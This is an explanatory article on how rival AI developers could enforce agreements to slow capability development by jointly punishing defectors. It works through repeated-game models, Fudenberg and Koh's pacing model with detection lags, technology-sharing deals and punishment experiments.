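# Joint punishment of defectors among rival AI developers without a neutral enforcer

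## Why an agreement among rivals needs a believable threat

Joint punishment is a penalty that several parties to an agreement impose together on a party that breaks it. It matters most where no court or regulator will impose the penalty for them. The subject has come up among companies building advanced AI because some of their leaders and staff want the option of pacing, which means developing more capable systems only as fast as safety work can keep up. The alternative is racing, which means developing capabilities as fast as possible.

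In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that outside experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules with a way to verify that everyone follows them. Until a government provides those, the companies would have to enforce any agreement themselves.

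Suppose three developers of roughly equal strength, A, B and C, agree that none of them will use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train new models in any quarter. Some months later, A's engineers work out that a training run of twice the permitted size would probably put A well ahead, and that B and C would not learn of it for a while. Breaking the agreed limit is called defection. A's managers may think the limit is wise and still be tempted to defect, because A alone would get the lead while all three firms would share the added risk.

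### The rule, the monitor and the penalty

An agreement among rivals needs someone to write the rule, someone to notice when a firm breaks it, and someone to punish the firm. Rivals can write the rule themselves, but they can easily write one too vague to enforce. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* gives an example from 1950, when the US agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling observed that the plan was hard to believe because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A limit on "reckless" AI development would have the same defect, whereas an inspector could at least measure whether a firm had exceeded a limit on computing power.

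A monitor, such as an auditor with access to the firms' data centers, can detect and report defection but cannot punish it. A neutral enforcer is a body that can impose penalties and does not compete with the parties. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that enforcement needs both an authority that can punish and an ability to tell when punishment is due. A guaranteed penalty has no effect on a breach that nobody detects. Writing about disarmament, he added that the only punishment nations could guarantee was what one party could inflict by denouncing the agreement.

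B and C are in much the same position. If A breaks the limit, they can stop observing it too, and perhaps harm A further. Unlike a court that fines A, B and C harm themselves by punishing it, so each may prefer to leave the job to the other (second-order free riding). They also compete with A, so either might welcome an accusation against A as an excuse to race.

Schelling noted that the law has long discouraged contracts in restraint of trade by refusing to enforce them. The parties may then look for another way to enforce their agreement. He cited a 1929 article about price-fixers in the garment trade who paid racketeers to set off explosions as the penalty for cutting prices.

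### One round and many rounds

The standard model of A's temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a firm earns 3 per period when all the firms keep to the limit and 1 when all of them race. A firm that races while its rivals hold back earns 5, and a firm that holds back while its rivals race earns 0. Treating B and C as acting alike, A's earnings per period are:

| | B and C hold back | B and C race |
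|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 5 | 1 |

A, B and C each earn more by racing, whatever the other two do. If they meet only once, all three race and each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if none had raced.

AI development may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, a July 2026 news report, applied the label without much argument. Researchers who study the question formally are more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each earn 2 per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 if both choose the safe option. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Both players do better if both race, so they have no reason to want an agreement. The dilemma appears only once the game includes a risk that builds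 up with unsafe play. Over a whole race, both players do better if both play safe when constant unsafe play carries more than about a 13 percent chance of losing everything at the end.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that the usual case for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. But it denies that racing is in each side's interest, because racing raises several kinds of risk and makes the opponent more likely to race as well. If this objection is right, A needs only to understand its own situation to hold back, and threats are unnecessary. The employees who signed the July statement evidently disagreed, since they wrote of "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The case for joint punishment therefore depends on the firms believing that the danger is large enough to make general restraint worthwhile but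 too small to make any one of them hold back by itself.

Within that range, future consequences can change A's choice. In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision each period and can react to what happened earlier. How much those later reactions matter to A depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff one period later. At 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. A firm that is short of cash, or whose managers expect to leave soon, has a low discount factor.

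The simplest threat that B and C can make is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then never cooperating again. A will believe it only if B and C would want to carry it out after A defected. Schelling described threats that fail this test, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The employer knows that the union would have no reason to strike once the threat had failed.

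Game theorists formalize this test as subgame perfection. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is subgame perfect if this holds from every point in the game onward, including points reached only after a breach. Grim trigger is subgame perfect when the firms are patient enough. Once everyone else is racing permanently, a firm earns 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so B and C would carry out their threat. An agreement with this property is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it at every stage, given how the others will respond to a breach.

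### How patient the firms have to be

Write δ for the discount factor. If A keeps to the limit forever, it earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1−δ) today. If A defects, it earns 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Keeping to the limit is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is A's gain from one period of cheating, and the denominator is the gap between its payoff from successful cheating and its payoff under punishment. No other punishment scheme in this game can lower the threshold, because a firm that races always earns at least 1 and permanent racing already holds A to that payoff. If B and C had another way to hurt A and were willing to keep using it, they could lower the threshold. Pushing A's payoff down to 0, for example, would lower it to 2/5, or 0.4.

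So far B and C respond one period after the breach. In practice a firm might hide a training run for much longer. The detection lag is the time between a defection and the moment rivals can respond to it. With a lag of k periods A collects 5 in each of them before its earnings fall to 1, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

In words, a payoff that arrives when the rivals finally respond must be worth at least half as much to A as the same payoff today. The required patience rises quickly at first:

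| Detection lag, in periods | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The firms may also doubt that the game will continue, because one of them could fail, a government could take over the field, or an accident could end the business for everyone. This risk has the same effect as extra impatience, since A collects nothing from periods that never arrive. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and there is a 5 percent chance in each period that the game stops. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Keeping to the limit is worth about 30.8 to A, while defecting is worth about 29.1 if B and C take six periods to respond and 31.3 if they take seven. A therefore does better by keeping to the limit if the lag is six periods, but not if it is seven. Without the risk of ending, the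 same firms could have tolerated a lag of thirteen periods.

Monitoring can deter A even if it isn't certain to catch a breach. Suppose that instead of being detected after a fixed lag, a breach has some chance of being detected in each period, and that B and C race from then on. With the same combined factor of 0.9025, a chance of about one in nine per period is enough to deter A. This assumes no false alarms, which is a strong assumption with grim trigger because one mistaken accusation would end the agreement permanently.

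These numbers follow from invented payoffs, and nobody knows the real ones. The direction of the effects is more dependable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a richer model of two AI firms and also find that a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain.

### The folk theorem

The same reasoning applies beyond this example. The result usually credited to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the single round does, by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger version. It uses each player's minimum, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player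 to when it responds as well as it can. With two players and enough patience, any feasible outcome that gives both more than their minimum can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The hard part of their proof is getting the punishers to punish, which is also the problem B and C face. Under an older method, anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn, as is anyone who fails to carry out that second punishment, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example in which this fails. The punisher loses 2 in every period of punishment, while the punished player earns 0. Each punishment in the sequence has to last longer than the one before it, and players who discount the future care little about distant penalties.

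With two players, a fixed period of mutual punishment can replace the chain of punishments. It starts again from the beginning if either player departs from it. With three or more, the others punish the defector for long enough to wipe out its gain, and those who took part then receive a slightly better deal than before. A player who shirks becomes the next target. This works only if the group can reward some members without rewarding all of them, so it is provably impossible in a three-player game where everyone always receives the same payoff. Rival AI developers would share the losses from a catastrophe but do not share profits, so they probably meet this condition. The proof does not show whether B and C could in practice agree on a reward for punishing A and deliver it.

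The theorem shows only which outcomes are possible, and there are many. Permanent racing is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the example above, at every discount factor, because if A expects B and C to race forever, A's best reply is to race forever too. Patient firms could also settle into taking turns breaking the limit. The theorem provides no mechanism for moving firms from a bad equilibrium to a good one, and a group that already races may keep racing even though every member is patient enough for restraint.

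Grim trigger may also fail because the firms could agree to abandon the punishment. After A defects, all three firms face earnings of 1 per period indefinitely when they could have 3. A can propose that everyone return to the limit, and B and C would gain by accepting. Agreeing after a defection to drop a punishment that would hurt everyone is called renegotiation. If A foresees it, A can earn 5 by defecting and then go back to earning 3, so the threat does little to deter it. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) showed that in many games this prospect strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. Subgame perfection does not rule out the problem, because it requires only that no player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, even if all of them would gain by abandoning it together.

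### A known last period

The reasoning above holds only if the firms always have future gains to lose. Suppose the agreement runs for exactly twenty quarters and all three firms know it. In the twentieth quarter, they all race because no one can be punished later. In the nineteenth, each firm knows the others will race next quarter whatever it does now, so it has no reason to hold back and races then too. The same argument applies to every earlier quarter, back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last round, the only equilibrium is defection in every period.

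An uncertain end is much less damaging. If the contest has a 5 percent chance of stopping each period, the firms always expect another period, and the only effect is to lower the discount factor. The damage grows with that chance, though. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a four-period lag, restraint fails once the chance exceeds about 11.5 percent per period. An agreement could therefore fail because the firms had begun to think the decisive stage of the contest was close, even if the rule and the monitoring had not changed.

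People cooperate in long finite games more often than the argument implies. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged this and discussed an explanation from other economists, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not purely calculating and will reward cooperation or punish a breach regardless. That doubt keeps cooperation from unraveling, because even a calculating player then has a reputation worth keeping. But Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that different assumptions about the unusual type of player support almost any outcome of the endless game, so the explanation shows that restraint is possible but not that it is likely.

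### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A's temptation is an example of the commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the other side knows from the start that keeping it will later be against the promiser's interest. Schelling illustrated this with a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but once free he has every reason to inform, and the two may find no way to make the promise binding. Schelling also pointed out that the "right" to be sued is valuable to a corporation, because nobody would lend to a firm that could not be made to keep its promises. AI developers might want a regulator with power over them for the same reason.

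Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why states sometimes fight although both would prefer a settlement. In one of his examples, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repetition does not help, however long they expect to live, because the one who is cheated may be dead and unable to retaliate. Much of the disagreement about whether rival AI developers can police one another is about whether leads in AI last. If a hidden training run could give A a permanent lead, B and C could not retaliate either, and no discount factor would make the agreement hold. If leads tend to erode, the repeated game is the better description.

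Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several of Fearon's cases to a common cause, large and rapid shifts in power. In his model, two states divide a benefit in each period, and either can fight to lock in a share, though fighting destroys part of the benefit. A state that is weak now but expects to be strong later has to offer its opponent enough to prevent an attack. It can hand over the whole benefit now, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less later than it could then win by fighting. When the shift is large enough, no believable offer satisfies the opponent, which attacks while it still has the advantage. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefit and both sides are very patient, the opponent attacks when the rising state's chance of victory is due to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

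AI developers could make each other a similar promise, even though they do not go to war. Suppose A is about to pull ahead and offers B and C later access to its best model if they keep to the limit in the meantime. Once A has its lead, it has more to lose by sharing the model, and B and C are too far behind to do much if it refuses. Their threat to race also weakens, because racing takes away much of the profit of a firm of equal strength but may hardly affect one that is two years ahead.

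Schelling's main remedy was to divide a large promise into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does will both worry about paying first. If they alternate small installments, neither risks more than one installment, and both can see what they would lose by stopping. The three developers might set a limit, review it every month, and impose a modest penalty each time one of them exceeds it. In the worked example, if shorter steps cut the one-period gain from defection so that a defector earned 3.5 instead of 5, the required discount factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, or from 0.84 to 0.67 with a four-period lag. The method works only if the dangerous activity itself comes in small steps. It would do little against a single training run large enough to settle the contest before B and C found out about it.

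## A model of two AI firms that can race or hold back

The example of A, B and C treats every period alike. A firm that cheats for six periods faces the same choices afterwards as a firm that never cheated, and the danger of racing appears only as a lower payoff. In AI development, a firm keeps the capabilities it built while its rivals were waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 paper on pacing, includes this accumulation in its model. The model also has an explicit risk of disaster, so it can be used to work out how dangerous the technology must be before two profit-seeking firms will hold back, and how long a breach can stay hidden before the threat of retaliation stops deterring cheating.

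### Speeds, safety and disaster

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time adds 2 to its capability, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has. Development itself costs nothing. The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities, A₁ and A₂.

Safety research and public institutions improve as well. Fudenberg and Koh represent this progress as a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed pulls away from the threshold, while a firm that is pacing develops at speed g and stays on it.

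A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, at a rate λ (the hazard) that depends on the gap between them. A constant hazard of 0.9 gives a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard never falls as the gap grows, though it may level off. It comes from capabilities that already exist, so it continues during a pause until the threshold rises to meet the frontier. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

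Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount the future at rate r, so a payoff of 1 at time t is worth e^(−rt) today. Fudenberg and Koh assume that r is greater than α − β, because otherwise an endless race without disaster would be infinitely valuable. This assumption is restrictive for a booming industry. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, they would have to discount the future at more than 69 percent a year.

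Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and count each firm's profit rate at that moment as 1. If both pace forever, profits grow at rate g(α − β) and no disaster happens, so pacing is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the firms live with the hazard. When the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing is worth

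R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

The hazard enters the formula exactly as extra impatience would. If it rises with distance there is no such simple formula, and Fudenberg and Koh summarize it by the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth:

λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β).

The effective hazard is an average of the hazards the firms meet during a race, weighted by how much of the racing payoff they earn at each date. Early dates usually count most, because firms discount later profits and may not survive to collect them. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at zero and reaches about 3.2 after one unit of racing, but the effective hazard is 0.9. If the hazard rises during the race, a less patient firm has a lower effective hazard for the same technology, because it gives less weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

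### How dangerous the technology has to be

Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies in which a firm's speed depends only on the present state (the two capabilities and the threshold), not on who did what earlier. Such strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if they are an equilibrium from every possible state. Their Theorem 1 divides the possibilities by the size of the effective hazard, with cutoffs at (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

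For example, if the hazard is constant and α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.

Permanent pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff. A firm that races gets at least R, because its rival can at most keep level with it, and the danger is the same as if both had raced from the start. No threat can hold a firm to an agreement that pays it less than R. Compared with pacing, racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits and λ_eff to the risk of losing them, so it pays more whenever the first is larger. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.4. The firms are then in the Deadlock game described earlier, where neither wants an agreement, although everyone else might judge a 33 percent chance of disaster per unit of time very differently.

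Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing together to racing, which is worth only 0.345. But a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α in growth, whereas two firms that slow together each give up only (1 − g)(α − β), because each also gains from the other's slower progress. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead paces until its racing rival draws level and then races again. It earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which they can both end up racing when both would prefer to pace.

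Above the upper cutoff, a firm that leads at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because a short period of safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead it gives up. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing from every state no longer is. Two firms that are exactly level can still be trapped in a race even when the danger is high. If one races, the other cannot lower the risk by slowing down, because the racing firm sets the frontier. In the version of the model with hidden development, Fudenberg and Koh find that a joint race from a tie remains a Nash equilibrium at any hazard.

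The pacing equilibrium in Theorem 1 contains no lasting punishment. If one firm gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, while the leader either waits or carries on, depending on how far the leader is above the threshold. Catching up is enough to deter a firm from racing ahead when each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

Two firms that have already raced may be unable to return to pacing. Waiting for the threshold costs them growth while the old danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the firms level at distance D above the threshold, waiting and then pacing is worth

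1/3.9 + (0.4 − 1/3.9)e^(−7.8D),

which falls below the racing value of 0.345 once D exceeds about 0.06. A race from the threshold covers that distance in about 0.12 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6 the firms have only about 0.04 units. After that they would rather keep racing, even though both would have preferred never to start.

Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favor pacing. Patience also favors pacing when the hazard rises with distance, but it does not affect either cutoff when the hazard is constant. This differs from the earlier repeated game, where a defector gained first and suffered later. When rivals respond instantly, a defector has no initial gain that impatience could make more attractive.

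### Why a firm would carry out the threat to race

Fudenberg and Koh then allow strategies that depend on past conduct, including grim trigger, in which firms punish any defection by racing permanently. Their Proposition 3 covers a wider class of profit functions, in which an extra unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by at least α and its rival's progress never helps it. The proposition also requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, however far ahead the frontier gets. Under those conditions, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing at every level the threshold will reach.

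One half of the proof is the point already made, that a firm can always secure the racing payoff by itself. The other half shows that the threat is credible. Suppose firm 1 has broken the agreement and will now race forever. Compare firm 2's payoff from racing with its payoff from any slower course that leaves it δ units of capability short. The slower course lowers the logarithm of its profit by at least αδ. The most it can save is the danger firm 2 would have met by going δ further from the threshold. A racing firm covers that distance in δ/(1 − g) units of time, so if λ̄ is the highest possible hazard, the saving is at most λ̄δ/(1 − g). Racing is at least as good whenever

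α ≥ λ̄/(1 − g).

This is the hazard ceiling rearranged. In the worked example, at a hazard of 0.9, firm 2 loses 2 and saves at most 1.8 for each unit of capability it forgoes.

As in the repeated game, the punisher therefore loses nothing by racing once the other firm has started, and it has no harsher penalty available. Second-order free riding should not arise, since neither B nor C would gain by leaving the racing to the other.

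But the penalty is the same danger that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. The argument also assumes that the risk of disaster depends only on the frontier, so a firm that retaliates from behind adds no risk until it takes the lead. If a second very capable system made disaster more likely, firm 2 would have a reason to hesitate before retaliating, and firm 1 might count on that.

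### A hidden lead that outlasts its discovery

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Proposition 4 adds a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, and only deployed models earn profits or create danger. Joint pacing is impossible whatever the lag if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and possible whatever the lag if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α. Between those values, if the hazard also stays below (1 − g)α at every distance, joint pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag L*.

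To find L*, suppose firm 1 starts racing in secret while firm 2 paces. Firm 2 discovers this after L units of time and then races forever. Firm 1's choices have no effect on profits until its first secret work is deployed, so count time s from that date. Its profit first grows at rate α − βg, since it develops at full speed against a rival moving at speed g. After a further L units, firm 2's own racing reaches the market and growth falls to α − β. By then firm 1 has a lead of (1 − g)L. With a constant hazard, its deviation is worth

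B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first integral is the payoff before retaliation takes effect and the second is the payoff afterwards. The factor in front of the second integral is the value of the lead. Firm 2 can stop the lead from growing but cannot close it, because both firms now develop at the same top speed. The defector's advantage lasts until a disaster ends the business, whereas in the repeated game it ended when rivals responded.

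With the worked numbers and a hazard of 0.9,

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9 = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

With no lag this equals 0.345, the value of racing. As the lag grows it rises toward 0.417, which is more than the 0.4 from pacing. Setting it equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6 the same steps give

B(L) = 0.4762 − 0.0916e^(−2.1L),

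and a longest tolerable lag of about 0.09. For any constant hazard between 0.5 and 1, the limit solves e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) = 0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ).

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of mutual racing (pacing is worth 0.400) | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.87 |
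| 1.00 or more | 0.333 or less | no limit |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheats gets a lead of 0.30. From then on it earns about 36 percent more than it would have if both had raced from the start, and its rival earns about 46 percent less. The firms keep pacing at that lag only because the danger of racing cancels out the gain from cheating.

The time unit is arbitrary, defined only as the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. If it were a year, 0.61 would be about seven months and 0.09 about a month, but a discount rate of 3 would mean the firms valued a dollar of profit a year away at only 5 cents. If it were thirty years, the discount rate would be a normal 10 percent a year and the tolerable lag about eighteen years, but racing would raise profits by only about 3 percent a year. Neither case describes a realistic AI company, so the numbers show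 how the lag and the hazard trade off but do not estimate a safe lag.

Patience helps less here than in the repeated game, where patient enough firms could tolerate any fixed lag. With a hazard of 0.9, lowering r from 3 to 2 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.61 to about 0.98. Even as r falls toward 1, its lower bound with these numbers, that lag rises only to about 2.6.

When capabilities accumulate, the firms' incentive to renegotiate the punishment depends on how long the breach lasted. At a hazard of 0.9, if a secret race lasts more than about 0.12 units, the frontier rises so far above the threshold that both firms do better to keep racing than to stop together and wait, so neither would want to cancel the punishment. After a shorter breach, both would gain by pausing and then pacing again, with the cheater keeping its small lead. Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium conditions do not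 rule out this bargain, so grim trigger may deter a large breach better than a series of small ones.

To shorten the lag, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator embedded in each company. They probably underestimate the problem, because they assume that undeployed AI models neither create danger nor speed up research. If a firm could use a secret model to develop the next one faster, its hidden lead would exceed (1 − g)L.

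### Unequal firms and firms outside the agreement

These results depend heavily on the firms having equal top speeds. Suppose firm 2 can develop no faster than 0.8, and keep the other numbers the same. Firm 1 can now be sure of at least 1/(1.8 + λ) by racing, which is more than 0.4 unless the hazard λ is at least 0.7. The lower cutoff for firm 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 because firm 2's threat is weaker. If firm 2's top speed is only 0.5, it is already at full speed when it paces, so it cannot speed up to punish firm 1, and the cutoff rises to 1. An agreement between a strong developer and a weak one therefore needs either a higher hazard or some other penalty.

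*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies inequality in a different setting. Two states choose once between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The states may differ in capability, and the winner may gain an advantage over the loser. When the states are nearly equal and the perceived harm of catastrophe is low enough, both race. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower also races while the leader holds back, but only until it draws level, because there is no final prize to win by going further.

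An outside developer can undo an agreement between the other two. Suppose it starts 0.2 below the threshold and develops at speed 0.7 while the threshold rises at 0.5. It crosses the threshold after one unit of time and determines the hazard from then on. The two firms that keep pacing then give up profit without making anyone safer. If the outsider could develop no faster than 0.5, it would never cross the threshold, and its progress would only reduce the others' profits.

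The model also assumes a disaster hurts both firms equally. If a disaster destroyed only the firm that caused it, the other firm would have less reason to want restraint and might profit from its rival's collapse.

Cooperation can still work with more than two firms if all of them can see what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies firms that can stop but never restart. In its model, the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once every firm has stopped. At a certain level of technology, a firm would choose to stop if its rival stayed where it was. If one of two firms stops at that level, the other sees this and prefers to stop too. The first firm can foresee this response, so neither goes further. The argument extends to any number of firms by working backward from the last one still developing. It requires no punishment, but stopping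 must be permanent. If firms can restart, the threat to resume could support an earlier stop, or it could keep the race going beyond the level where they would otherwise have stopped.

### Doubts about the danger and about the rival

Both firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the hazard and where the threshold is, but real developers disagree about both. Suppose that in the worked example firm 1 thinks the hazard is 0.4 and firm 2 thinks it is 0.9. Firm 1 values racing at 0.417 and will not hold back, whatever firm 2 threatens. Firm 2 would then face a rival that never stops racing, and it might not know this in advance.

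In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may be a type that races regardless of the consequences, and news that one firm has stopped takes a random time to reach the other. In one numerical example without such types, endless racing is an equilibrium whenever the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, while with shorter delays the race stops in every equilibrium. If the firms are worried enough that their rival is such a type, neither chooses to stop in any equilibrium, and the race ends in disaster.

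Learning sooner what a rival is doing does not always help when firms doubt each other. Suppose, in the same numerical example, that each firm thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that the other is willing to stop. With an average delay of 3 units, an agreement to stop at the same moment can hold. With a delay of 1 unit, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, since it now loses little by waiting, and both race forever. With a delay of half a unit, stopping first can become worthwhile again, because a willing rival will follow quickly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. Better monitoring may therefore help most when firms already have some reason to believe that their rivals want the agreement.

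An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal article 2016), describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses, only once, how much to skimp on safety to go faster. More teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other. In a one-time race, a team cannot use what it knows about a rival to punish it later, so information lacks the benefit it has in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The two results are compatible, but together they create a difficulty for a monitor of AI firms, because a report that a firm has kept to the limit may also reveal how close the race is.

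The finding that greater danger favors pacing depends on safety catching up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* also considers a danger that remains forever after development stops. In that case, only the growth of the risk restrains the firms. A uniformly higher level of risk makes them race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

### A prize at the end

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, neither firm can win the race for good. A lead raises a firm's profit, but there is always more to develop, and the rival can always respond. Many people in the field instead expect some breakthrough to settle the contest. If a firm reached that breakthrough through a hidden training run, its rival would have no chance to retaliate, so the second part of B(L), which covers retaliation, would never occur.

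*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race between two states for such a prize. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI. The first state to reach transformative AI gains in every later period while the other loses, and neither can make any further moves.

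The states can avoid the race if the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard does no research of its own. The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader is certain to win the prize. Stafford and Trager compare this deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology. If either side breaks the deal, both return to what they would have done without it, which usually means racing.

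Whether the deal holds can depend on the gap between the two firms. In one numerical example, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three or more ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the deal failed at every gap because the leader no longer feared a race enough to keep sharing. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier in their model.

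The leader could instead pay the laggard money, but the gap would then widen with each discovery. Eventually the laggard might be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expects this may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant and so preserves the laggard's threat to race. This partly solves the commitment problem that A faced when it offered B and C later access to its best model, but sharing has to begin while the laggard can still race.

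Stafford and Trager also let the laggard do research in secret. It can hide its discoveries as long as it doesn't use them, and the leader learns of the breach only if an accident occurs or the laggard starts to work openly. This secrecy makes a deal impossible for some parameter values. A deal can survive if transformative AI is probably far away, or if accidents are likely or harmful enough to outweigh the laggard's chance of winning.

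Under their agreement, the leader keeps doing research and the frontier keeps advancing, so it is not a form of pacing, but it does reduce the number of developers taking risks from two to one. Sharing could also repair a breach. Retaliating by racing leaves the cheater's lead intact in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas a cheater that handed over what it had secretly learned would close the gap.

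## Experiments and simulations in which rivals can punish each other

In the two-firm pacing model, a firm can punish a racing rival only by racing too, which endangers both. Firms B and C might prefer a penalty that falls mainly on firm A, such as refusing to share research with it, even if they also lose something. Economists have tested whether people will pay to impose such a penalty, mostly with students and small sums of money. Other researchers have simulated the same choice in an AI race.

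### People who pay to punish

The usual test is a public-goods game, in which each player can keep money or put it into a project that benefits the whole group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play it in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per period. Every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each student earned 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each earned 20. If one student kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that student earned 44 and the others earned 24.

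The students played ten periods of this plain game and ten periods of a version with a second stage, in which they saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each penalty point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that period. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and the cost rose to 30 tokens for ten points. In the example above, three points were enough to make free riding unprofitable, since they cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8. The three contributors could impose this penalty by assigning one point each, at a cost of 1 token per person.

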